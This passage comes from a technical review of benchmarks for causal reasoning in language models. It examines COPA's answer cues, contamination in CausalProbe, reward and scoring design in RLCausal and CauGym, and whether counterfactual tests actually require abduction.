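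To neutralise the cues, the researchers wrote a twin for each training question, with the same alternatives but a new premise that makes the other alternative correct. In the twin of the humming question, the woman trembles, so she was probably nervous. Every alternative in the new training set, Balanced COPA, is correct once and wrong once, so the correct answer can no longer be predicted from the alternatives alone. In a check on 100 originals and 100 twins, the majority answer of three crowd workers was right for all of the originals and 97% of the twins.

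The researchers then trained RoBERTa and BERT on each version and tested them on COPA's original 500 test questions. They divided the questions into 190 "easy" ones, which the model given no premises had answered correctly in all three runs, and 310 "hard" ones.

| Model | Training questions | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original, 500 | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | Balanced, 500 | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
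| BERT | Balanced, 1,000 | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | Original, 500 | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced, 500 | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced, 1,000 | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

BERT had been using the cues, since its 12-point advantage on the easy questions disappeared after training on the full balanced set, but its overall accuracy fell by only two points. Kavumba and colleagues conclude that BERT learns the task to some degree when the cues no longer help. The evidence that balancing improved performance on hard questions is weaker. When the original and balanced training sets each had 500 questions, balancing raised BERT's score on hard questions by about one point and RoBERTa's by almost nothing, both well within the variation between runs. The larger gains came when the balanced set had twice as many questions.

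Balancing removes cues in the alternatives alone, but not associations between the premise and an alternative. *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons* (2021) reproduces twin questions that share two alternatives, that the sun was rising and that the grass was cut. The original premise is that a body cast a shadow over the grass, and the new one is that the garden looked well-groomed. A program could get both right by matching related words, linking shadows with the sun and well-groomed gardens with cut grass.

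Programs based on word associations did quite well on COPA long before modern language models. One from 2011 measured how often words from the premise and each alternative occur near each other in a large collection of texts, and scored 65.4%. A refined version reached 71.4% by 2017. Kavumba and colleagues say that associative reasoning is largely enough for COPA.

*Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) later shuffled the words within each alternative, and RoBERTa still averaged 78%. The paper takes this as a sign that the model relies on superficial cues. But shuffling keeps all the content words, so a person could often choose correctly too. The result shows that many COPA questions don't depend on sentence structure, not that the model ignored what the words mean.

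### CRASS and e-CARE

Two newer multiple-choice tests, e-CARE and CRASS, both from 2022, appear often in the current literature. e-CARE has about 21,000 questions in the same format as COPA, which crowd workers wrote from statements of general knowledge. It also includes written explanations, which need a different kind of scoring. CRASS has 274 counterfactual questions with four options each. A made-up question in this style is: "A man drops a glass on a stone floor. What would have happened if he had dropped it on a pillow?"

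Neither test supplies a causal model or data from which to derive the answer. You have to know that glass breaks on stone and that pillows are soft. That is causal knowledge, and applying it to a changed situation may take some inference, but a model could also choose correctly just from having read many sentences about pillows and broken glasses. Yang and colleagues include both tests, along with COPA, among those where good performance is not enough to demonstrate causal reasoning, partly because a model can pick the option whose wording is closest to the question's.

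They also found badly written questions in e-CARE. One asks for the effect of "He analyzed the composition of the soil" and offers the choices "He discovered many different elements" and "He did it". Another asks why a woman sells rose seeds for a living. The keyed answer is that Maria plants a lot of roses, but nothing indicates that Maria is the woman.

The most recent scores in *Caliper* are for models that had to answer immediately:

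| Model | CLadder, intervention | CRASS | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.6% | 94.2% | 82.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 59.8% | 89.8% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.6% | 90.5% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 63.8% | 95.5% | 82.8% |
| Chance score | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Models that score about 60% on CLadder without writing out their reasoning score 90% or more on CRASS. This fits with CRASS mostly testing everyday knowledge, which a model can use immediately, and CLadder mostly testing calculation. Consistent with this, accuracy on CRASS and e-CARE fell sharply when *Caliper* replaced the nouns with placeholders, although that also removes information a person would need to answer. The e-CARE scores cluster around 82%, which may be partly because some questions have no defensible answer.

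### Questions from newly published text

One way to reduce the chance that models have already seen the answers is to write questions about events that happened after their training. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with CausalProbe-2024 in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write questions about BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024. The training data of the four models they tested ended between September 2021 and August 2023.

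The benchmark has three parts. The easy and hard parts have 3,461 questions each, and every question has a short background passage and one correct option. For the hard part, GPT-3.5 summarised an article, extracted several causes and effects, and then generated false ones as the wrong options. In the third part, each question has one to four correct options.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
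|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe, easy | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe, hard | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

Chi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to how recent the text is. They distinguish "level-1" causal reasoning, which retrieves known causal facts, from "level-2" reasoning, which can derive new ones, and conclude that the models can do only level-1 reasoning.

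Chi and colleagues' own table gives a reason for doubt. ChatGPT generated the questions in CausalNet, which they also describe as fresh, yet three of the four models did better on it than on the older e-CARE. They suggest that text written by ChatGPT may resemble what ChatGPT learned from. That is reasonable, but if so, a test's publication date alone doesn't determine how familiar it is.

CausalProbe's hard questions are more difficult than COPA's as well as newer. A COPA question offers two short sentences to choose between, while a hard CausalProbe question has a news passage and wrong options that GPT-3.5 generated to be misleading. People also did worse on the hard questions. Chi and colleagues gave 260 of them to volunteers who had at least a master's degree and had passed a screening test on similar questions. Three volunteers answered each question, and at least two of the three agreed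 with the answer key on 89.2% of the questions. By the same majority measure, Kavumba and colleagues' crowd workers had scored 100% on original COPA questions.

So people lost about 11 points between the two tests, while Claude 3 Opus lost 30. The human drop can't be explained by COPA being in training data. The comparison is rough because different people took the two tests, but it suggests that part of the models' drop came from harder or faulty questions. The rest of the drop is sizeable and could be due to unfamiliar text, to options that mislead models more than people, or to both.

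Faulty answer keys explain only a small part of the models' errors. Compared with the full set, Claude's accuracy was four points higher (73.3%) and Llama 2's was slightly lower on the 232 questions where most volunteers agreed with the key.

Chi and colleagues also used a statistical method to check whether the models had seen the text before. It examines the words to which a model assigns the lowest probabilities, on the assumption that unseen text contains more very unlikely words than familiar text. Llama 2 and Llama 3 assigned higher probabilities to CausalProbe's least likely words than to COPA's. On the method's assumption, this suggests that the models were more familiar with CausalProbe, although Chi and colleagues interpret it as a sign that CausalProbe was new to them. CausalProbe's longer passages may also make each word easier to predict. The articles' publication dates are better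 evidence that the models had not seen them.

Scores on the third part of the benchmark depend heavily on the scoring rule. All the models did badly when they had to name every correct option and no others. Under a more lenient rule, which accepted an answer that missed some correct options but included no wrong ones, GPT-3.5 scored about 75% and Claude about 85%. Most of these questions have two or three correct options, so if there are four options in all, a model that names just one at random will pass 50% to 75% of the time under the lenient rule. GPT-3.5's score may therefore be hardly better than guessing one option, although Chi and colleagues find it encouraging that the models rarely chose a false option.

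A cleaner test of memorisation would use the same procedure to write questions about articles published before and after a model's training cutoff, then compare the two scores. The passages, the misleading options and the errors in the answer key would then affect both sets equally. CausalProbe can no longer serve as fresh text for models whose training data extends past April 2024.

### What makes a good question

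Yang and colleagues end their review with four criteria for benchmarks, which they call desirable but not strictly necessary. A benchmark should ask about interventions or counterfactuals, in causal rather than merely correlational language. It should be open-ended, so that the model can't pick from a list. It should be scalable, so that a test-writer can add variables one at a time and see how accuracy changes. The answers should not be retrievable from training data, so fictional or uninformative names are preferable.

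COPA and e-CARE fall short on most of these criteria. CLadder does much better, especially with its nonsense stories, but its questions are not open-ended. CausalProbe uses recent news to try to keep models from retrieving the answers, but it is still multiple-choice.

The criteria don't include the check that revealed the cues in COPA, which is to train a model on the options without the question and see whether it beats chance. Nonsense names wouldn't have prevented that problem, because the cues were words like "a" and "the". A short answer can be ambiguous even without such cues. Yang and colleagues mention the case where A causes B and B causes C, with no direct arrow from A to C. Asked whether A causes C, a model could reasonably answer "yes", because A causes C indirectly, or "no", because the graph has no direct arrow between them.

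Open-ended questions are usually harder to mark, which is a serious drawback if the score is used as a training reward. Questions with numerical answers are an exception because a program can check them.

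## Numerical answers checked against a causal model

A guess is far less likely to pass when a causal question asks for a number. Two studies have trained models on such questions. The variables in Lu and colleagues' dataset, RLCausal, are named v0 to v9, so a model has nothing to recall about them. The questions in Chen and colleagues' dataset, CauGym, are about things like traffic congestion and school grades, or about invented words. Both studies report large gains from outcome rewards.

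### A question from RLCausal

Every RLCausal question fully describes a system of ten yes/no variables by giving the causal graph and the probability of each variable under every combination of its direct causes. A program generates the graph and the probabilities at random. The training questions come from 80 such systems and the test questions from 200 others, so remembering training answers doesn't help on the test.

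In the prompt that Lu and colleagues print as an example, v8 affects v6 both directly and through v7, and v4 is a common cause of v8 and v7. The intervention question asks for the distribution of v6 if somebody sets v8 to 1. The prompt gives v4 a 0.51 chance of being 0. With v8 at 1, v7 is 0 with probability 0.49 if v4 is 0 and 0.58 if v4 is 1, so

$$P(v_7=0 \mid do(v_8=1)) = 0.51 \times 0.49 + 0.49 \times 0.58 = 0.534$$

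With v8 at 1, v6 is 0 with probability 0.50 if v7 is 0 and 0.53 if v7 is 1, so

$$P(v_6=0 \mid do(v_8=1)) = 0.534 \times 0.50 + 0.466 \times 0.53 = 0.514$$

The correct answer is [0.51, 0.49]. The program that computes the answer key works the same way, using variable elimination, which sums over one variable at a time until only the target is left.

The same prompt has a matching association question, about the distribution of v6 when v8 is observed to be 1 rather than set to 1. The observation raises the probability that v4 is 0 from 0.51 to 0.61, so the calculation is different, but the result is again 0.514. A model that confused observing v8 with setting it would therefore get full marks on both questions, while one that ignored v8 would answer 0.49 and get both wrong. Asking for a number makes it harder for a shortcut to succeed, but whether a particular shortcut fails still depends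 on the numbers in the question.

### How close an answer has to be

Lu and colleagues compare the model's answer $p$ with the key $q$ by total variation distance:

$$D(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

For a yes/no variable, this distance is the difference between the two probabilities of a 0. Both answers are rounded to two decimal places. As printed, the reward requires a distance below 0.01, which after rounding means an exact match. The printed accuracy metric allows a distance of up to and including 0.01, so it also accepts 0.50 or 0.52 in the example. A model that picked at random from the 101 possible values between 0.00 and 1.00 would be right about 1% of the time under the reward's rule and about 3% under the metric's.

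Guessing near the middle could do somewhat better, because many answers are averages, which cluster there. If the answer is the equally weighted average of two random probabilities, it will be within a hundredth of 0.50 about 6% of the time, which is still far below the chance score on yes/no questions.

The researchers also recalculated accuracy with looser thresholds, up to 0.2, and found that models trained by RLVR were often exactly right where models trained by SFT were only roughly right. A threshold of 0.2 would let causal mistakes pass. In the hospital example, where treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.65, it would accept 0.50, the raw rate among treated patients.

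Even exact matching after rounding misses some errors. In one printed response, the model multiplies 0.22 by 0.51 and gets 0.1112 instead of 0.1122, but its final answer, rounded to 0.52, is still correct.

### Questions on which the intervention changes nothing

On many randomly generated questions, the intervention doesn't change the answer. Setting a variable doesn't affect its causes, for example, and a small effect can disappear when the answer is rounded. A model that ignored the intervention could still get these questions right, so Lu and colleagues removed them from their main analysis, along with questions where an observation doesn't change the answer. Of the 8,000 test questions of each type, their filter keeps 2,098 intervention questions, 3,940 association questions, and 712 counterfactual questions.

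The table gives accuracy with and without the filter for Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model was tested on the same type of question it was trained on.

| Model | Intervention, filtered | Intervention, all | Association, filtered | Association, all | Counterfactual, filtered | Counterfactual, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, RLVR | 50.0% | 47.9% | 26.3% | 39.6% | 7.0% | 38.3% |
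| 3B, SFT | 56.4% | 51.7% | 36.0% | 47.1% | 10.7% | 44.3% |
| 7B, RLVR | 90.4% | 90.2% | 57.4% | 73.6% | 13.6% | 66.2% |
| 7B, SFT | 58.2% | 58.0% | 40.4% | 53.4% | 15.3% | 51.0% |
| 32B, RLVR | 97.4% | 95.8% | 78.0% | 85.3% | 16.4% | 73.3% |
| 32B, SFT | 69.8% | 68.6% | 48.0% | 62.1% | 18.1% | 59.2% |

The filter hardly affects the scores on intervention questions. When an intervention makes no difference, the model still has to work out the ordinary probability of the target variable, which can take just as much calculation.

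On counterfactual questions, the filter reverses the result. Over the full test set, the 32B model trained by RLVR scores 73.3% and beats SFT by 14 points. On the 712 filtered questions, it scores 16.4%, slightly behind SFT, so it got about 79% of the other 7,288 right. The model had become good at calculating probabilities, which was all that most of the "counterfactual" questions required.

The training questions probably had the same weakness. The researchers describe the filter only as a step in analysing the results, and the training set contains all 100 questions they drew for each of the 80 systems. If the proportions were similar to those in the test set, a model that left out at least part of the counterfactual reasoning would still have received the full reward on around nine in ten counterfactual training questions. The argument from equal rewards applies here too, although the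 questions involve no familiar names.

The 32B model trained on counterfactual questions scored 96.4% on intervention questions, but on the filtered counterfactual questions it did about as well as a 32B model trained only on association questions, which scored 18%. Lu and colleagues also read a sample of responses and found no attempt, before or after training, to infer the noise variables, which is the abduction step of a counterfactual inference. Explaining the method in the prompt made little difference.

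Some of the 16% may be due to the tolerance. If the filter keeps questions where the intervention changes the answer by only 0.01, and the metric accepts errors of 0.01, an answer that ignores the intervention would still be marked correct on those questions.

### What the rewards taught models of each size

RLVR beat SFT on intervention and association questions at 7B and 32B, but lost on all three question types at 3B. Much of its advantage at 32B comes from being able to work through the calculation before answering, which the SFT models can't do. Before RLVR or SFT, the 32B model scored 89.4% on filtered intervention questions when prompted to reason first, compared with 69.8% after SFT. RLVR added only 8 points to that 89.4%, but at 7B it raised the score from 51.0% to 90.4%.

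A model that prints a number without any working can score 58% or 70% because many of the answers are in the prompt. In the example above, the only cause of v2 is v8, so when v8 is set to 1, the distribution of v2 is one line of the description, [0.97, 0.03]. Lu and colleagues sort questions by how many variables are relevant to the answer. The 7B SFT model scored 99% on intervention questions with one or two relevant variables, 13% on those with three or four, and 16% on those with five or more. Questions with one or two made up just over half of the filtered set. The 7B RLVR model scored 99.9%, 92% and 59% on the same three groups. Some calculation without working does seem possible, because the 32B SFT model correctly answered 46% of the questions with three or four relevant variables.

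The 3B model, by contrast, usually tried to work through the sums before RLVR and usually gave a number straight away afterwards. Its accuracy on intervention questions rose from 16.5% to 50.0%. All of the improvement came from simple questions, where accuracy rose from 24% to 90%. On questions with three or four relevant variables, accuracy fell slightly, from 10.4% to 8.6%.

Lu and colleagues print a response from the untrained 3B model that suggests why. On the question about v2 after somebody sets v8 to 1, the model copies the correct values, 0.97 and 0.03, from the prompt. It then multiplies them by irrelevant probabilities, makes an arithmetic mistake, and answers 0.33 and 0.31, which don't add up to 1. It would have earned the full reward if it had stopped after copying. The researchers say the high failure rate of such calculations may explain the change. An outcome reward strengthens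 whatever method gets the most answers right, which for this model was copying.

In the larger models, the working itself improved. The researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini to check for derivation errors, such as treating an intervention as an observation or assuming that two variables are independent when they aren't. In one sample of 80 responses from the 7B model, the share with such an error fell from 40% before RLVR to 16% after. The models also became less likely to write one huge sum and more likely to eliminate variables a few at a time. These figures are rough, because o4-mini agreed with the first author on only 25 of 30 responses when judging errors, though on 37 of 40 when classifying the method.

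The high scores on intervention questions are good evidence of valid inference, because the systems are new to the model, the names are meaningless, and guessing earns almost no reward. The main reservation is that some questions, like the printed one about v6, have the same rounded answer whether v8 is set or only observed. A second filter could keep only questions where the two answers differ.

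### CauGym's seven tasks

Chen and colleagues ask for seven different quantities:

- The average treatment effect is how much more likely the outcome would be if everyone had the treatment than if no one did. In the hospital example, it is 0.15.
- The effect of treatment on the treated is the same difference among those who actually had the treatment. Treated patients in the hospital are mostly severe cases, who benefit more, so it is 0.18.
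- The controlled direct effect is the effect of the treatment while intermediate variables stay at fixed values.
- The natural direct and natural indirect effects are two tasks. They separate the part of the effect that bypasses an intermediate variable from the part that goes through it.
- The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are also two tasks. They ask, for instance, how likely it is that an untreated patient who didn't recover would have recovered with treatment. The data usually allow only a range, so the question asks for a bound.

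For the effects, the model must give a yes or no and a number to four decimal places, in a fixed format. For the bounds, it gives only the number. Scoring is by exact match, and the training reward depends on the final answer and the format.

The main experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that initially scored 27.2% on the CaLM benchmark. A short round of SFT, known as a cold start, raised its score to 51.0%, and GRPO on 3,500 questions then raised it to 93.5%. Replacing GRPO with PPO gave 92.1%, and replacing it with SFT gave 70.2%. The researchers also tested much larger models without further training, including the full DeepSeek-R1 (57.0%), OpenAI's o3 (55.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (44.8%). These three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

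The comparison with o3 is less striking than it looks because Chen and colleagues' model had practised on thousands of questions in the style of the test. They built these training questions by replicating the method used to build CaLM. The model had therefore learned which quantity each phrasing refers to, how to write the answer, and how much to round, while the other models had to work these out from the prompt.

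The low score of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B is hard to explain by a lack of causal ability. It averaged 5.9%, with 0.4% on the average treatment effect and zero on four other tasks, while the 14B model scored 59.4% on the average treatment effect before any of this training. The simplest of these questions need only one subtraction. Many of Qwen3's answers probably failed because of their format or because the model ran out of space, although format can't be the only cause, since it scored 18% and 23% on the remaining two tasks. The paper doesn't break down the large models' errors, so this is a guess.

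On some tasks, a model could also guess the right answer even though it is given to four decimal places. In one printed question, 67.51% of students would have strong leadership skills if all had excellent attendance. Students who already have both make up 43.49%, so the other 24.02% would have to come from those with poor attendance. Only 14.26% of students have poor attendance and weak skills, so all of them could have had strong skills with excellent attendance. The upper bound on that share is therefore 1.0000, which a model could easily guess. Other questions of this kind may have equally guessable answers, because a bound on a probability can't go above 1 or below 0. The paper doesn't report a chance score.

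### Five altered tests

Chen and colleagues made five new test sets of 700 questions each to find out whether their models had learned more than the phrasing of the training questions.

| Test | What changes | SFT | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaLM | Nothing | 70.2% | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| Rephrased | The wording of the whole question | 62.2% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| Omitted | The wording, and no line naming the task | 39.5% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
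| Deconfounding | Only questions that need adjustment for a confounder | 53.9% | 80.8% | 86.5% |
| Redundant | Two useless facts added | 66.3% | 88.9% | 92.0% |
| Insufficient | Two necessary facts removed | 54.4% | 78.2% | 86.5% |

The small drop in scores on rephrased questions is evidence that the models don't rely on exact wording. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the new versions, scored higher on them than on the originals (65.2% versus 57.0%), perhaps because they were in its own phrasing.

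The omitted test removes the line that tells the model what to consider, such as the average treatment effect of one variable on another. SFT lost 31 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 20, but the models trained with rewards lost only about 3. The paper presents this as evidence that they had internalised the theory. Another possible explanation is that they had learned which quantity the answer key uses. Without the line, a question may ask only whether the outcome would be more likely under some treatment, and then request "the calculation result" as a number. A solver could reasonably report the probability under the treatment, but the answer key has the difference between two probabilities. Training on thousands of such questions teaches a model to give the difference. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the average treatment effect fell from 74% to 22% without the line, and an inability to subtract seems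 unlikely to explain the drop.

The deconfounding test comes closest to the hospital example. In one question, talent affects both market demand and, through the weather, stress. The prompt gives the probability of low stress for each combination of demand and talent, with two intermediate variables held fixed, and says that talent is low with probability 0.6188. The effect of low demand on the probability of low stress is

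$$(0.7671-0.8770)\times 0.6188 + (0.7114-0.8610)\times 0.3812 = -0.1250$$

The sign is the same for both levels of talent, so a yes/no answer wouldn't require weighting, but a numerical answer does. However, the prompt supplies exactly the numbers the formula needs, so a model could get the right answer by combining them all, without working out from the graph that talent is a confounder.

Redundant facts should defeat that shortcut, and GRPO's 92.0% there suggests that the model wasn't relying on it. The distractors in the printed example are easy to spot, though, since two of them concern an invented variable called "ddzl", which isn't in the question and doesn't lie between the variables that are. A harder test would add figures broken down by a collider, which look just like the figures for a confounder but should not be used. (The printed "original" of this example also lacks a probability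 that the calculation needs, which then appears in the redundant version. That is probably a slip in the figure, because the version has three new facts instead of two.)

The prompt in the insufficient test includes an instruction to output a set phrase if the question can't be solved. Every question in this set lacks necessary facts, so a model that always gave the phrase would presumably score 100%. The test would be more informative if it also included complete questions under the same instruction, to show how often a model wrongly refuses. GRPO's 86.5% is still notable because its training questions were all meant to have an answer, and such training might have led it to produce a number regardless of the prompt.

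Two changes to the training show that the high accuracy on the omitted test is fragile. Chen and colleagues first removed the part of the reward given for laying out the reasoning in the required format. They describe the resulting decline as marginal, which is true of five of the six test sets, but accuracy on the omitted test fell from about 90% to 65.1%. In the second variation, they trained only on questions whose variables have meaningful names. Accuracy on CaLM fell by 4 points, to 89.1%, but accuracy fell to 52.7% on the omitted test and 76.0% on the rephrased test.

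The researchers conclude that random names in training discourage reliance on superficial cues. This is plausible and matters for reward design, because the benchmark score alone would hardly have revealed the difference. But the omitted score also fell by 25 points when the names stayed the same and only the format reward changed, so it may be sensitive to small changes in training generally.

### An answer key that contradicts its question

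Chen and colleagues introduce their dataset with an example that appears to have the wrong answer. It concerns the effect of traffic congestion on "appearance", an arbitrary pairing, and there is no confounder. The probability of high appearance is 0.4358 when congestion is low and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question asks whether, for the cases with low congestion, high appearance would have been more likely if congestion had been high. The natural answer is no, with a change of −0.3847, but the answer key gives "Yes" and 0.3847. The key is the same in the preprint and in the version published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

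The reversal comes from the printed solution, which defines the effect as the probability under low congestion, which these cases actually had, minus the probability under high congestion. That is the usual direction for an effect of treatment on the treated, if low congestion counts as the treatment. But the question is about a switch from low to high. Questions of this type always follow a template about what would have happened under the value the group did not have, so the same reversal could affect all of them. One example can't establish that it does, but it could be checked using the full set of answer keys and CaLM's definition of the task.

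If the reversal is general, a model that reads the question in the ordinary way will get both the yes/no answer and the sign of the number wrong, and training with rewards will teach a model to answer the opposite of what the question asks. The scores are compatible with this: o3 (30.0%) and DeepSeek-R1 (22.0%) both do worst on the effect of treatment on the treated, while the GRPO model scores 90.0%. A learned sign convention could account for up to all of the 60-point gap between o3 and the GRPO model on this task.

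This task accounts for little of the overall gap between the GRPO model and o3. On the other six tasks, the GRPO model averages 94% and o3 averages 60%, so excluding this one narrows the gap only from 38 points to 34.

Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. The rephrased and omitted versions of the traffic question are about whether high appearance would be less likely, so the natural answer is now yes. If other questions changed in the same way and kept their answer keys, DeepSeek-R1 should have done much better on them, but it scored about 33% on the rephrased questions for this task and 21% on the omitted ones. It could still have gotten the number wrong, since −0.3847 and 0.0511 are both reasonable responses to a request for the result. The paper's error analysis attributes most of the cold-start model's mistakes on this task to choosing the wrong variables to adjust for, but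 it has no category for a reversed sign.

### What a gain from training proves

A model can improve during training for reasons that have little to do with whether the rewarded answers are correct. Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that rewards with no information about the right answer raised the scores of some Qwen models. Part of a gain may therefore come from bringing out abilities the model already had, or from making its answers tidier.

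This is relevant because both causal studies rely mainly on Qwen models. Neither study reports the obvious control, which is to repeat the training on the same questions with random rewards. CauGym's format experiment removes a format reward and keeps the reward for correct answers. The opposite experiment, training with the format reward alone, is needed to show how much of the gain comes from tidier output.

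Chen and colleagues did repeat their training on other models, which helps.

| Starting model | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 21.3% | 56.0% | 86.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.1% | 41.1% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.4% | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 29.6% | 72.7% | 91.6% |

The Llama model also improved, so the gains probably aren't specific to Qwen models. But it had already learned to write out long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so its result doesn't show how an ordinary Llama model would do. Mistral-7B improved much less, and with redundant facts its GRPO version did worse than its SFT version (36.3% against 42.1%). This broadly fits Lu and colleagues' finding that rewards help most when a model can already do some of the reasoning. But the smaller Qwen model had the same kind of earlier training as the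 Llama model and gained far less, so earlier training isn't the only factor.

The table also doesn't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of the cold start. For the main 14B model, 24 of the 66 points gained on CaLM came from the cold start, before any rewards. Most of those 24 points came from the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, where accuracy rose from 1.4% to 78.8% for necessity and from 6.6% to 71.4% for sufficiency. Such a jump from a small amount of imitation looks more like learning the form of the answer than learning to reason about causes.

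Results on tests written by other researchers better show how far the new skill extends. Chen and colleagues report that the trained 14B model improved from 57.7% to 71.9% on CLadder, whose yes/no questions involve similar calculations. On CLEAR, which tests whether models understand causal graphs, it improved from 43.3% to 47.2%. On the easy part of CausalProbe, which asks about news articles and involves no calculation, it went from 80.3% to 80.5%. Its average on three mathematics tests was almost unchanged, at 72.9% compared with 72.7%. The gains shrink quickly as the questions become less like those in training, although Chen and colleagues call the generalisation impressive. The rewards taught the model to calculate causal effects from stated probabilities, but there is little sign that they improved its causal reasoning elsewhere.

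## Counterfactual questions with a hidden fact to infer

Lu and colleagues found no attempt at abduction in the responses they read, yet models do well on many tests with "counterfactual" in their names. One reason is that many of these tests contain no hidden fact to infer, so they don't require abduction.

### How a counterfactual question turns into an intervention question

In the Lübeck lecture slides, working out what a pupil named Joe would have scored with more homework requires first inferring his personal noise term from his actual score. If the slides had given the noise term, his actual score would be irrelevant, and one would only need to put a new number into an equation.

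More generally, let $e$ be what happened in the case and $u$ the hidden facts. The probability that Y would have been $y$ if X had been $x'$ is

$$P(Y_{x'}=y \mid e)=\sum_u P(Y_{x'}=y \mid u)\,P(u \mid e)$$

Abduction supplies the last factor, the only one that contains $e$. If the question states $u$, or if the causal model has no hidden facts, what actually happened doesn't affect the answer, and the question is an intervention question worded as a counterfactual.

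In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that much research on language models has blurred this distinction. One of their examples is a 2024 study in which Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add numbers in base 9. The sum of 27 and 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. Getting 100 requires a different rule, but the model doesn't have to infer a hidden fact. Vashishtha and colleagues grant that many of the researchers they list were studying robustness and did not use "counterfactual" in its causal sense.

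Some 2026 papers still use "counterfactual" loosely. In *Better Think Thrice* (2026), a counterfactual question changes a premise, and the model has to understand the change and work out what follows. In *The Path Not Taken* (2026), counterfactual reasoning means finding a new input that makes a program behave in some chosen way. This involves working backwards, but towards an input for a new run rather than a hidden fact about an old one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), which is about systems that predict how a situation will develop, argues that without abduction, a supposed counterfactual is only "conditional generation with causal language attached".

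### CounterBench

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) designed *CounterBench* to keep models from answering from memory. They objected that counterfactuals had no dedicated benchmark and that earlier studies had mostly used commonsense questions, which models can often answer from prior knowledge. Their 1,200 yes/no questions therefore use invented names, and half the answers are yes within each question type and difficulty level. These are good precautions against recall and against models that always give the same answer, but they don't give the model a hidden fact to infer.

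Here is a shortened version of one of their questions. Nuv causes Druk. The absence of Druk causes Plog, Plog causes Skrim, and either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, which causes Wrox. Would Wrox occur without Nuv? Without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog, Skrim, Zimb and Wrox all occur. The answer is therefore yes, whether or not Nuv really occurred. In a wrong response that the researchers print, the model makes a mistake in following the rules forwards, because it assumes that each absence causes the next.

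Without guidance, GPT-4o scored 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 51.9%, and GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five types. With a prompt that set out a step-by-step procedure, GPT-4o scored 89.4% and DeepSeek-V3 91.8%. Two doctoral students averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions. The printed response without guidance is only "No", so some of the gain may come from working through the rules before answering.

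The paper describes the procedure's "abduction" step as inferring hidden conditions from observed facts. But models are instructed in the prompt to collect the facts stated in the question and not to infer any others, although one of the worked examples includes an inferred fact. Models reach about 90% with this instruction, which suggests that most of the questions don't need abduction.

Vashishtha and colleagues cite CounterBench as a case of the collapse, and they are right about most of its questions. Even the "conditional" questions, which include an observation, define that observation as holding in the changed world, so it is one more given fact. The exception is the "backdoor" type, where something causes both the event being changed and the outcome. Suppose Pexu is the only cause of Kraz, and Pexu without Kraz causes Hwax. Would Hwax occur if Kraz had not occurred? The wording implies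 that Kraz did occur, so Pexu must have occurred too, and the answer is yes. Inferring Pexu takes one small step of abduction. Even with the procedure, GPT-4o scored 76.5% on backdoor questions, compared with 88% to 100% on the other types, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 83.0%, compared with 90% or more.

### Programs with a hidden number

Vashishtha and colleagues try to make abduction necessary by using short Python programs whose output depends on an input x and a hidden number r. The model gets the program and the result of one run. The task is to determine what the output could have been for a different x with the same r.

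This example adds a final step to one of their printed programs. The hidden r is a whole number from 2 to 8. If x is over 15, the result is x + r when r is under 5 and r·x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, the result is r − x. The program then returns the result modulo 4 (the remainder after division by 4). With x = 10, the output was 1. What could it have been if x had been 20?

- Abduction: with x = 10, the result was r − 10. This leaves a remainder of 1 only if r is 3 (because −7 is 1 more than −8) or 7 (because −3 is 1 more than −4).
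- Intervention: set x to 20 and leave r alone.
- Prediction: if r is 3, the result is 23 and the output is 3. If r is 7, the result is 140 and the output is 0.

The answer is the set {0, 3}. Vashishtha and colleagues put such a remainder step into their training programs so that several values of r can fit the same run. Real cases are often ambiguous in the same way. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that different hidden states may explain the same observations, and the hospital table likewise left a range of answers for the severely ill patient. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) recounts that statisticians have traditionally worked out bounds when the facts don't determine a single answer. For a program, a set of possible outputs serves the same purpose.

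Each question has a second version that reveals r. If the example stated that r was 7, one could compute the answer, 140, without using the first run, so the second version is an intervention question about the same program. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions is meant to show how much difficulty the model has with abduction.

To produce the programs in bulk, the researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet draft templates, which they checked by hand. A generator fills the gaps in each template with numbers, operators and whole blocks of code, so two programs from the same template can have quite different structures. The four kinds of program are simple if/else programs like the one above, longer if/else programs, programs with three hidden numbers, and programs with while loops, which repeat a block of code until a condition fails.

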